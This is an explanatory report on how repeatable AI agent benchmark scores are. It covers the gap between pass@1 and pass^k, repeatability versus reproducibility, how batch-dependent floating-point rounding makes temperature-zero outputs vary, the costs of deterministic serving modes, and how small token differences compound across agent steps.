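# Rerunning a model on a subset of tasks to test whether agent benchmark results repeat

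## What the probe is and which question it answers

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests how well a language model can use tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database to get things done. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model completed. To check whether that result repeats, evaluators can choose a sample of the tasks and run the same model on it several times in the same set-up. This simple check answers a narrower question than the one most readers want a benchmark score to answer.

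### How one score arises

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced 2,910 short tasks on web pages. In one task, the page shows three look-alike tables named Orders, Invoices and Payouts, and the model must filter the Invoices table for late payments in euros and then click Apply. A grader, in this case a small program, then inspects the page. It passes the attempt only if the Invoices table has both filters, the other tables have none, and the model committed the change with the right Apply button. A task in any agent benchmark has the same parts: instructions, an environment to act in, and a grader.

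A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it prompts and tools and feeds the results back. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop between them. The model receives everything so far as its context and writes an output. The scaffold parses the output into an action, such as a click or a database query, and the environment returns a result. The scaffold adds that result to the context and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit (20 steps in ComponentBench). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as the model and scaffold together, so an agent's score depends on both.

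A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with model output, tool calls and tool results in order. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from GitHub. These used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or more than 400,000 per attempt. The grader, a set of automated tests on the repaired code, records only a pass or fail for each attempt.

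The standard summary of those passes and fails is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and passes task i on cᵢ of those attempts, the estimate of pass@1 is the average of cᵢ/m over the N tasks. With m = 1, this is the share of tasks that passed. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run the agent once per task and report this share, although the name pass@1 suggests an estimated probability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covers seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, and in most cases the leaderboard holds one trial per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is an exception, with five attempts per task for each agent.

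Benchmarks score single attempts partly out of habit, inherited from older tests of code generation, and partly because of cost. Sometimes the choice is deliberate. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, in which an agent orders tests and medicines in a simulated patient record. The benchmark's developers score one attempt on the grounds that a single wrong action can have significant consequences. That is a fair reason to care about first attempts, but it doesn't show that one attempt is enough to measure how well an agent does on them.

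### Temperature zero and the expectation of identical runs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks the next token. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. In the usual formula, token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

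where T is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73%. At T = 0.5 it has about 88%, and at T = 0.1 the other token has almost no chance left. The formula breaks down at T = 0 itself, so software treats zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. The technical name is greedy decoding.

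People expect identical runs at temperature zero because the model no longer picks tokens at random. The same prompt should give the same token scores, and so the same first token. That token joins the context, so the next token should also be the same, and so on to the end of the output. The scaffold then makes the same tool call. If the tool returns the same result, the second step starts from the same context and the whole trajectory should repeat, which would make a second run a waste of money.

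The companies that serve the models don't promise fully deterministic output at temperature zero. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *adjust parameter values* describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. Anthropic has warned its developers that even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, says the setting removes the deliberate randomness "but not quite all of it". The remaining variation is large enough to matter for agents, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores moved by whole percentage points between temperature-zero runs.

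Many recent models don't let developers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a developer requests a non-default temperature, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can do so too. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) repeated a counting test on ten models and could fix the temperature at zero on only one, because the other nine had no temperature control. Evaluators can still rerun such models at the default temperature, but they can expect some variation from sampling in addition to any that would remain at temperature zero.

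### The probe

To carry out the probe, an evaluator fixes the model version, the scaffold with its prompts and tools, the step limit, the grader and the temperature. The evaluator then draws a sample of the benchmark's tasks and does several runs, each consisting of one attempt at every task in the sample. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the environment.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, reports a typical rerun, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, five times. The prompt and the 500-step limit stayed the same, and only the task seed, the number from which software derives its random choices, changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a stricter design, which they call a "same-input rerun". They ran each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times for every combination of model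 and temperature, keeping every input identical. If two of those five runs differ, the patient's case and the prompt can't be the cause.

Researchers rerun only a subset of tasks to save money. An agent calls the model repeatedly within one task, and the context grows with each step. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt for four leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its rerun of 13 tasks took 156 attempts and cost about $115, or roughly 74 cents an attempt. At that rate, running all 89 tasks once would cost about $66 for a single model, and ten runs would cost about $660. Comparing many models would multiply the cost further. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the computing budget covered four attempts per task for 13 of the 16 models and only one for the other three.

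The probe produces a grid of results. The invented example below shows five tasks and three runs, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Task B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Task C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Task D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Task E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| **Score** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | |

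Each column is a run, and its total is the score the evaluator would have published if that had been the only run. All three totals are 60%, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that the result repeats perfectly.

Each row shows one task's results across the runs. Tasks A and B always pass and task E always fails, but tasks C and D flip, meaning they pass in one run and fail in another. The totals agree only because the agent lost task C and gained task D in run 2. By chance, both tasks could have failed in the same run, giving a score of 40%, or both could have passed, giving 80%.

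Two other measures capture the variation between attempts that pass@1 misses: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In the grid, 9 of 15 attempts passed, so pass@1 is 60%. Four of the five tasks passed at least once, so pass@3 is 80%, and only two passed every time, so pass^3 is 40%. Real agents show a similar gap. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. A single run could not have separated those 12 from the others.

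Someone comparing two models by their overall scores needs to know how much the column totals vary, while someone checking whether an agent can do one particular thing, such as exploit a certain security hole, needs the row for that task. The row doesn't show how the agent behaved, because each cell holds only the grader's verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues found agents that failed a task on every run, which would appear as a row of zeros, but placed materially different medical orders each time.

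### Three questions about one score

Suppose that an agent scores 60% on a benchmark. A reader might want to know any of the following:

- Would this score come out again here?
- Would another team get it?
- How good is the model at such tasks?

The probe tests whether a model would get a similar score if it ran the same tasks again with the same scaffold, on the same machines or the same provider's service. If the total scores barely change between runs, another run would probably score about the same. If they vary by five points, a two-point lead over a rival in single runs is weak evidence that the model is better.

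Another team would use its own machines, perhaps a different provider, and quite possibly its own scaffold. Rerunning the original set-up doesn't measure the effect of those changes, which can be large. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 at temperature zero in two scaffolds. It solved an average of 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one and 35.4% in the other, while the standard deviation between runs stayed below two points in both. An evaluator who reran only one of those agents would have seen a fairly steady score and missed the 28-point gap.

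The 500 GitHub problems in the benchmark stand in for software repair in general. Performance uncertainty is how far the benchmark score may lie from the model's true success rate on that wider kind of task, including tasks outside the benchmark. An agent that behaves the same way every time and passes three of five tasks will always score 60% on them, so the spread between its runs is zero. But five tasks are a tiny sample, and on five others of the same kind it might pass one, or all of them. More runs of the same five would not reduce this uncertainty, because the spread between runs does not measure how much tasks differ from one another.

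*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) makes this distinction for its own experiments, which run coding agents many times on a single data-prediction task. It explains that benchmarks with many tasks estimate how results generalise across tasks, whereas its repeats estimate "variation within one configuration". A 50-task probe falls between these designs, which is probably why people misread it. Its average score carries some information about performance because it covers a sample of tasks, but the agreement between its runs carries none.

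### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity "carried out under the same conditions of measurement", which include the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, and repetition over a short period. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when conditions change, and a valid statement of it must specify which ones changed. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, also asks for a list of the unchanged conditions, as far as is practical.

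For agents, the procedure is the tasks, the scaffold and the grader, and the instrument is the model as a particular server runs it. Run-to-run reproducibility, meaning how closely results agree when nobody deliberately changes the set-up, is what NIST calls repeatability. Agreement across teams, machines, providers or scaffolds is reproducibility in NIST's sense. The mapping is weak where an evaluator reaches a model through a company's service, because the evaluator can't verify that the instrument stayed the same. The experiments in *Identical Runs, Different Results* used hosted services whose software builds, load and routing the researchers could not hold constant. On such a service, "the same conditions" means the same as far as the customer can arrange. NIST's condition that measurements be repeated over a short period therefore matters more than it may seem to, because a provider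 can change a great deal in a month.

The probe measures only the size of the random error, which NIST defines as the difference between one result and the average of infinitely many repeats under the same conditions. Repetition cannot reveal what NIST calls systematic error, the difference between that average and the true value. If the true value is the success rate on all tasks of a given kind, an unrepresentative choice of benchmark tasks produces systematic error.

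Machine-learning papers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" loosely. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a roleplay benchmark, runs six models three times each on 200 cases with the configuration fixed, and calls this "the most direct form of reproducibility". It is repeatability by NIST's definition. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) uses "reproducibility analysis" for ten repeated runs on fixed sets of 100 items. The *cua-speedrun* benchmark uses "repeatability", which is closer to the standard term, although the seed differs between its runs.

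Some of the confusion over terms comes from official sources. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results hold up when checked. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) shows that the ACM cited the international measurement vocabulary for its terms but then departed from it. The ACM later swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", as *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) records, so the meaning of either word in a computing paper can depend on the year. The review recommends returning to the measurement vocabulary and suggests "reproducibility under same conditions" as a more recognisable name for repeatability. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) adds that neither term means anything until someone states the conditions.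 The list of what stayed fixed between runs is therefore a safer guide to what a benchmark paper tested than the term it uses.

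## Why a model at temperature zero can answer the same prompt differently

At temperature zero, two runs of the same prompt can give different answers only if the token scores differ, and these scores do vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order changes with the other requests in progress.

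### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds this to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 to get 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The true total is 1,238, so the first answer is slightly too low and the second slightly too high.

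Longer sums have more possible answers, depending on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lists eight numbers that can add up to 102 different totals.

Language models are especially exposed to rounding errors because they usually calculate with low-precision numbers. The common format, bfloat16, has 16 bits, of which only seven store the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 values, so the gap between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 is 8/128 = 0.0625. A token's score can be 12 or 12.0625, but nothing in between. From 16 to 32, the gap doubles to 0.125. The float16 format has ten such bits, which reduces the gap between 8 and 16 to about 0.008, and float32 has 23, which reduces it to about a millionth.

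*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the number format determines whether the order of addition changes the sum. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0078. Adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is too small on its own to change the rounded sum. In float32, both orders give the same answer.

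### How a busy server changes the order

A model computes every token score from sums over thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides that work among many cores. A kernel is the small program that carries out one such operation on the GPU. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the usual explanation for varying output misses the main cause. That explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the kernel adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab quotes an example from a paper by Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

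A short test by He provides evidence against the usual explanation. A GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time, even though the task involved plenty of parallel work and rounding. Modern kernels rarely add results in the order they arrive. They split a sum in a fixed way and combine the parts in a fixed order, and the calculation of token scores from a prompt typically includes no additions that depend on arrival order.

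In a second test, He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied it again as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, but the two results differed because the GPU divided the sums differently for the larger multiplication. Each calculation gave the same result whenever He repeated it.

A model server gathers requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, which is much faster than processing them one by one. The batch size depends on the load. A customer who sends the same prompt twice may land in a batch of 5 and then in a batch of 40, and the kernels will group the additions differently. The operator could fairly call the server deterministic, since the same set of requests would always give the same outputs, but the customer controls only one request in that set.

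The missing property is batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026), a scheme for deterministic serving, defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the condition as an equation. In simplified form, if F(x; B) is the output for request x in batch B, then

F(x; B) = F(x; B′) for all batches B and B′.

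In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same prompt to a small Gemma model on two GPUs under ordinary serving, changing only the other requests in the batch. With no other requests, all pairs of runs matched token for token. The share of matching pairs fell to 72.4% in batches of two, 43.6% in batches of four and 21.8% in batches of eight. The batch size stayed fixed within each comparison, so the lengths of the other requests matter as well as their number. The server pads short prompts to the length of the longest, which changes the shape of the calculation.

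In the same paper, Qi and colleagues also report an exception to He's account. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU with the default attention software, repeated runs of a prompt that was alone in its batch produced more than one token sequence. The variation stopped when they switched that software off. So some commonly used kernels vary even when the batch stays the same, and an evaluator with a private GPU can't assume that sending one request at a time will make the output repeat.

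### Where batch size enters the calculation

Three operations inside a language model add up long lists of numbers, and He's essay goes through them in order of difficulty.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. When the batch is large, the kernel gives each list to one core, which adds the squares in order. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and adds their partial sums at the end, which changes the order of addition.

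Matrix multiplication makes up most of the model's computation. The kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to use every core of a large GPU, so the kernel may also split the sums within each tile. For very small batches, it may switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in its own order.

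Attention, the operation that lets a token use information from earlier tokens, is the hardest to keep fixed because its sums run over the whole preceding text. While generating text, the model processes one new token per request at a time, so a server with few requests has to split the stored text among its cores to keep them busy. It might treat 1,000 stored tokens as one block or as four blocks of 250.

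How the server splits up a single request can also affect the answer. Xin and colleagues give the example of a 150-token text. If the server reads 100 tokens in one pass and then generates the other 50 one at a time, it groups the sums differently than if it reads all 150 together. Servers also cache the results of earlier requests and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same text. An agent sends much the same growing context at every step, so one run may reuse its earlier steps from the cache while the next run has to recompute them.

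Deterministic software settings don't remove this dependence. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, used the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and still found that batch size changed the results. That mode makes a calculation repeatable only if its shape stays the same, and changing the batch size changes the shape.

### From a shifted score to a different word

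Most of these shifts don't change the output, because they matter only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. If the best token scores three points higher than the next, a shift of 0.0625 can't change which token the model picks.

Qi and colleagues recorded a case in which the top-scoring token changed 280 tokens into an answer. Its score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, one bfloat16 step in that range, and the runner-up overtook it. Yuan and colleagues give another example. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In a second answer to the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the lead in the first answer was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. That is also one bfloat16 step for scores between 16 and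 32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured changes in token probabilities rather than changes in the output text. They put ten exam questions to each of four models 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions, on four kinds of processor. They tracked the ten likeliest tokens at each position, up to the point where any run diverged. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

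This pattern follows from the temperature formula in the previous section. With two candidate tokens and T = 1, the first has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

where z₁ and z₂ are the scores. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and close to zero near 0 and 1. Raising z₁ by 0.0625 takes a probability of 50% to 51.6%, but one of 99% only to 99.06%. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores underneath varied by similar amounts everywhere.

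The noise was also similar across models, processors and model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. So if one model's answers vary more than another's, the more likely reason is that near-ties occur more often in its output, or that its output is longer and has more places for them to occur. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator might be able to estimate how susceptible a model is to this variation from the token probabilities of a single run.

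One changed token can change the rest of an answer, because it becomes part of the context for every token after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later near-ties between tokens split the 992 again. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

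Divergence can begin much earlier. Khatri ran three small models on film-review sentences, text messages and general questions, and compared batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, and by the 20th token the two runs had diverged for 25% of them. In float16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in float32 no text diverged. The Feynman prompt probably diverged later because a biography opens with fixed facts, whereas Khatri's models were continuing raw text, which has many more plausible continuations.

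### Changes in benchmark accuracy

Two answers can differ in wording and still get the same grade. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much both wording and grades vary. It tested five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Each combination ran ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. For some combinations, accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best and worst runs.

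Atil and colleagues also introduced two measures of agreement: the share of questions for which all ten outputs are identical character for character, and the share for which all ten give the same final answer. On college mathematics with worked examples, GPT-4o scored 0% on the first and 50% on the second. It answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one run (pass@10 in this report's terms) and 44% in every run (pass^10). Agreement was lower for longer outputs, as we would expect from the near-tie mechanism.

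Atil and colleagues could not establish the cause because the models ran on other companies' servers, but they speculated that batching and caching were responsible. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, it gave identical output each time, which fits He's later explanation.

Yuan and colleagues, who had full control of their machines, tested four open models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500).

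| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, float16 | AIME'24, float32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so each attempt passes through many more near-ties. On MATH500 in bfloat16, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged somewhere between configurations, against 2.2% in float32. The paper's often-quoted standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the same model varied by about one point. The 12 configurations also include different hardware, so the 9.15 combines variation between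 runs with variation between set-ups.

Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Fu and colleagues found more variation with large batches. These results may not conflict, because Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at a fixed batch size, while Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed which other prompts were in the batch. Neither result supports a general rule that small batches reduce variation.

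Server load alone can have a much smaller effect on accuracy. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, another open model, the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark under three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as in the invented grid of the previous section. But the model answers these short problems in one reply and gets most of them right, so the result is weak evidence about agents, which make many calls in a row.

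### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

The direct remedy is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. For matrix multiplication, He used one kernel configuration for all shapes, which reduced speed by about 20%. For attention, he fixed the size of the blocks instead of their number, so a stored text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

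Kernels normally adapt to the batch to run faster, so fixing their choices slows the model down. In He's test, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another serving program, compared with 61.5% for He's version. In 50 trials with different batches, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt, while its deterministic mode produced one.

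Those figures come from a small model on a single GPU, and the slowdown is greater on larger installations. Xin and colleagues measured both programs in 2026 with two bigger models on four GPUs. Deterministic mode multiplied the time per output token by 1.59 to 6.34 in SGLang and by 2.83 to 10.3 in vLLM. The top of each range comes from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so an evaluator would see a smaller slowdown at a moderate load. Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's mode slightly more than doubled the time for small groups of requests. Deterministic mode also slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that total throughput fell by 56% when only one of 11 requests sharing a server needed deterministic output.

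Newer designs try to avoid most of this slowdown. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape so that ordinary kernels always run the same calculation. Qi and colleagues fix the shape only for requests that need repeatable output, which added 5% to 7% to the running time in vLLM. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and freeze the few batch-dependent values that decide which kernel runs, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. These are research systems, and an evaluator who wants deterministic output today will more likely use the modes built into the two main programs.

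Both programs leave the mode off by default. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labeled it a beta feature in late November 2026. The mode now works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, whereas an earlier version of the page required NVIDIA's H- or B-series. The tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that can also use a seed to fix the random draws above temperature zero. Xin and colleagues found that these seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

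Calculating in float32 is a partial alternative. The order of addition still varies, but the rounding errors are so small that they seldom decide a near-tie between tokens. Yuan and colleagues estimate that float32 doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in bfloat16 and converts each part to float32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when using it.

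Even exact batch invariance makes outputs repeatable only within one installation. A different type of GPU can run different kernels, and a different number of GPUs can change how they combine their partial sums. An evaluator's own runs in a deterministic mode can therefore match each other but still differ from another team's.

### Causes that a customer cannot see

Evaluators who use a company's hosted model can't switch on any of these modes themselves, and their results can vary for other reasons too. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some versions limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch and drop the excess. Other customers' tokens could then displace part of a request, which would alter the calculation far more than rounding does. Hydari and Iqbal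 list such load effects among the causes of varying output, and Qi and colleagues mention token dropping as a problem for future work, but neither paper measures how often it happens. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself make output vary. Xin and colleagues compared 18 kernel settings for the expert layers of Qwen3-30B and found that all of them produced bit-for-bit identical results.

Very short number formats can also make a model's answers vary. Some servers use 8-bit numbers and rescale all the values in a batch by one shared factor, which they compute from the batch. An unusually large value in one customer's request can then change the rounding in the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues note that a server of this kind can't be batch-invariant unless it uses a separate factor for each token or one fixed in advance.

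A provider can also move a model to different GPUs, lower its precision or update it under the same name, and customers may never find out. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations and showed that hardware changes alone can alter answers at temperature zero. Fu and colleagues cite work on auditing providers by comparing outputs over time to detect whether a company has substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Batch effects complicate such audits because they make an unchanged model's output vary too.

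According to Hydari and Iqbal, setting a seed usually can't remove any of this variation on a managed service. Sending the same request many times can measure the total variation, or noise floor, but not how much of it comes from batching, routing or a change of model.

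## How small differences in output change an agent's result

A changed word in an agent's output can change a command and therefore the rest of the attempt, whereas a changed word in a single answer often does no harm.

### From one word to a different outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero diverged on a task about Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task was to let programmers loop over those pages directly. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched inside one file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first inserted the new code in the wrong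 place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second looked more carefully at the code, found the right place and passed.

The two prompts were identical up to token 94, so the runs could have diverged there only if two tokens were almost equally likely. After the searches, the prompts differed by whole passages, which can change the model's choice even when one token is clearly the most likely. The agent loop amplifies small differences because a changed token alters a tool call, the tool's output alters the next prompt, and the new prompt makes further changes likely.

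The narrower search may not have caused the failure, because both runs had many later chances to go right or wrong. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from just after each search and comparing the pass rates.

### How divergence grows with length

A simple model gives a sense of how much the number of steps matters. Suppose that two runs have taken the same actions up to some step, and that they have a chance q of diverging at the next one. If q is the same at every step, whatever happened before, the chance that all L steps match is

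(1 − q)^L

If two runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each step (q = 0.02), about 36% of pairs would still match after 50 steps (L = 50). Over 10 steps, 82% would match, and over 200 steps only 2% would.

The model wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. Two runs can make the same tool call after differently worded reasoning, and if that wording stays in the context, the next step is more likely to differ. The value of q also varies between tasks. If half the tasks had q = 0 and the other half q = 0.04, the average would still be 0.02, but 56% of pairs of runs would match over 50 steps instead of 36%.

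Some evidence suggests that q is highest at the start. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe divergence in their clinical agents as "immediate rather than cumulative". In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, the median pair of runs differed from the first action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.0. About 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which left little room for later divergence.

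Longer attempts tend to vary more. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required several searches, with ten runs per question at temperature 0.7. Questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences of actions, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Difficulty could explain part of this, since a hard question can make an agent backtrack, which adds steps, and also act differently from run to run.

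The choice of model can affect how much an agent's runs vary more than the length of the runs does. On 50 SWE-bench tasks, Mehta found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and Llama 3.1 70B only 28, but the number of steps varied far more between Llama's runs. In a small test at temperature zero, with five runs on each of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated their actions exactly on every question, while Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences. So temperature zero can be enough to make some models repeat their actions on short tasks.

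Runs that diverge can still reach the same result. In Yagubyan's experiment, runs usually chose the same tools in the same order but often used different details, such as another search phrase. Failure had no clear link to variation in these details, but it was linked to variation in the choice of tools. The half of the model and task combinations with more consistent tool choices gave correct results 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the other half.

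In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the models allowed it. The agents took similar kinds of action in each run, but the order varied, and they often failed to repeat a success.

The simple model can be extended from actions to outcomes. Suppose that once two runs diverge, they behave like two separate attempts, each with a chance p of passing. One passes and the other fails with probability 2p(1 − p), so the chance that the two results differ is

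[1 − (1 − q)^L] × 2p(1 − p)

With q = 0.02 and L = 50, a task that the agent passes half the time would give different results in 32% of pairs of runs. Results for a task that it passes 95% of the time would differ in only 6% of pairs, although the paths diverge just as often.

### 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences change a benchmark score. They ran each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Attempts averaged about 31 tool calls.

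Qwen3-32B is a general model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for agentic coding. The researchers ran both on their own GPUs with vLLM. They ran Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, through Mistral's own service. They used two scaffolds. They wrote the first, a minimal program called nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview had trained in it.

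The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, as percentages. The recommended temperature is the one each model's developers suggest.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
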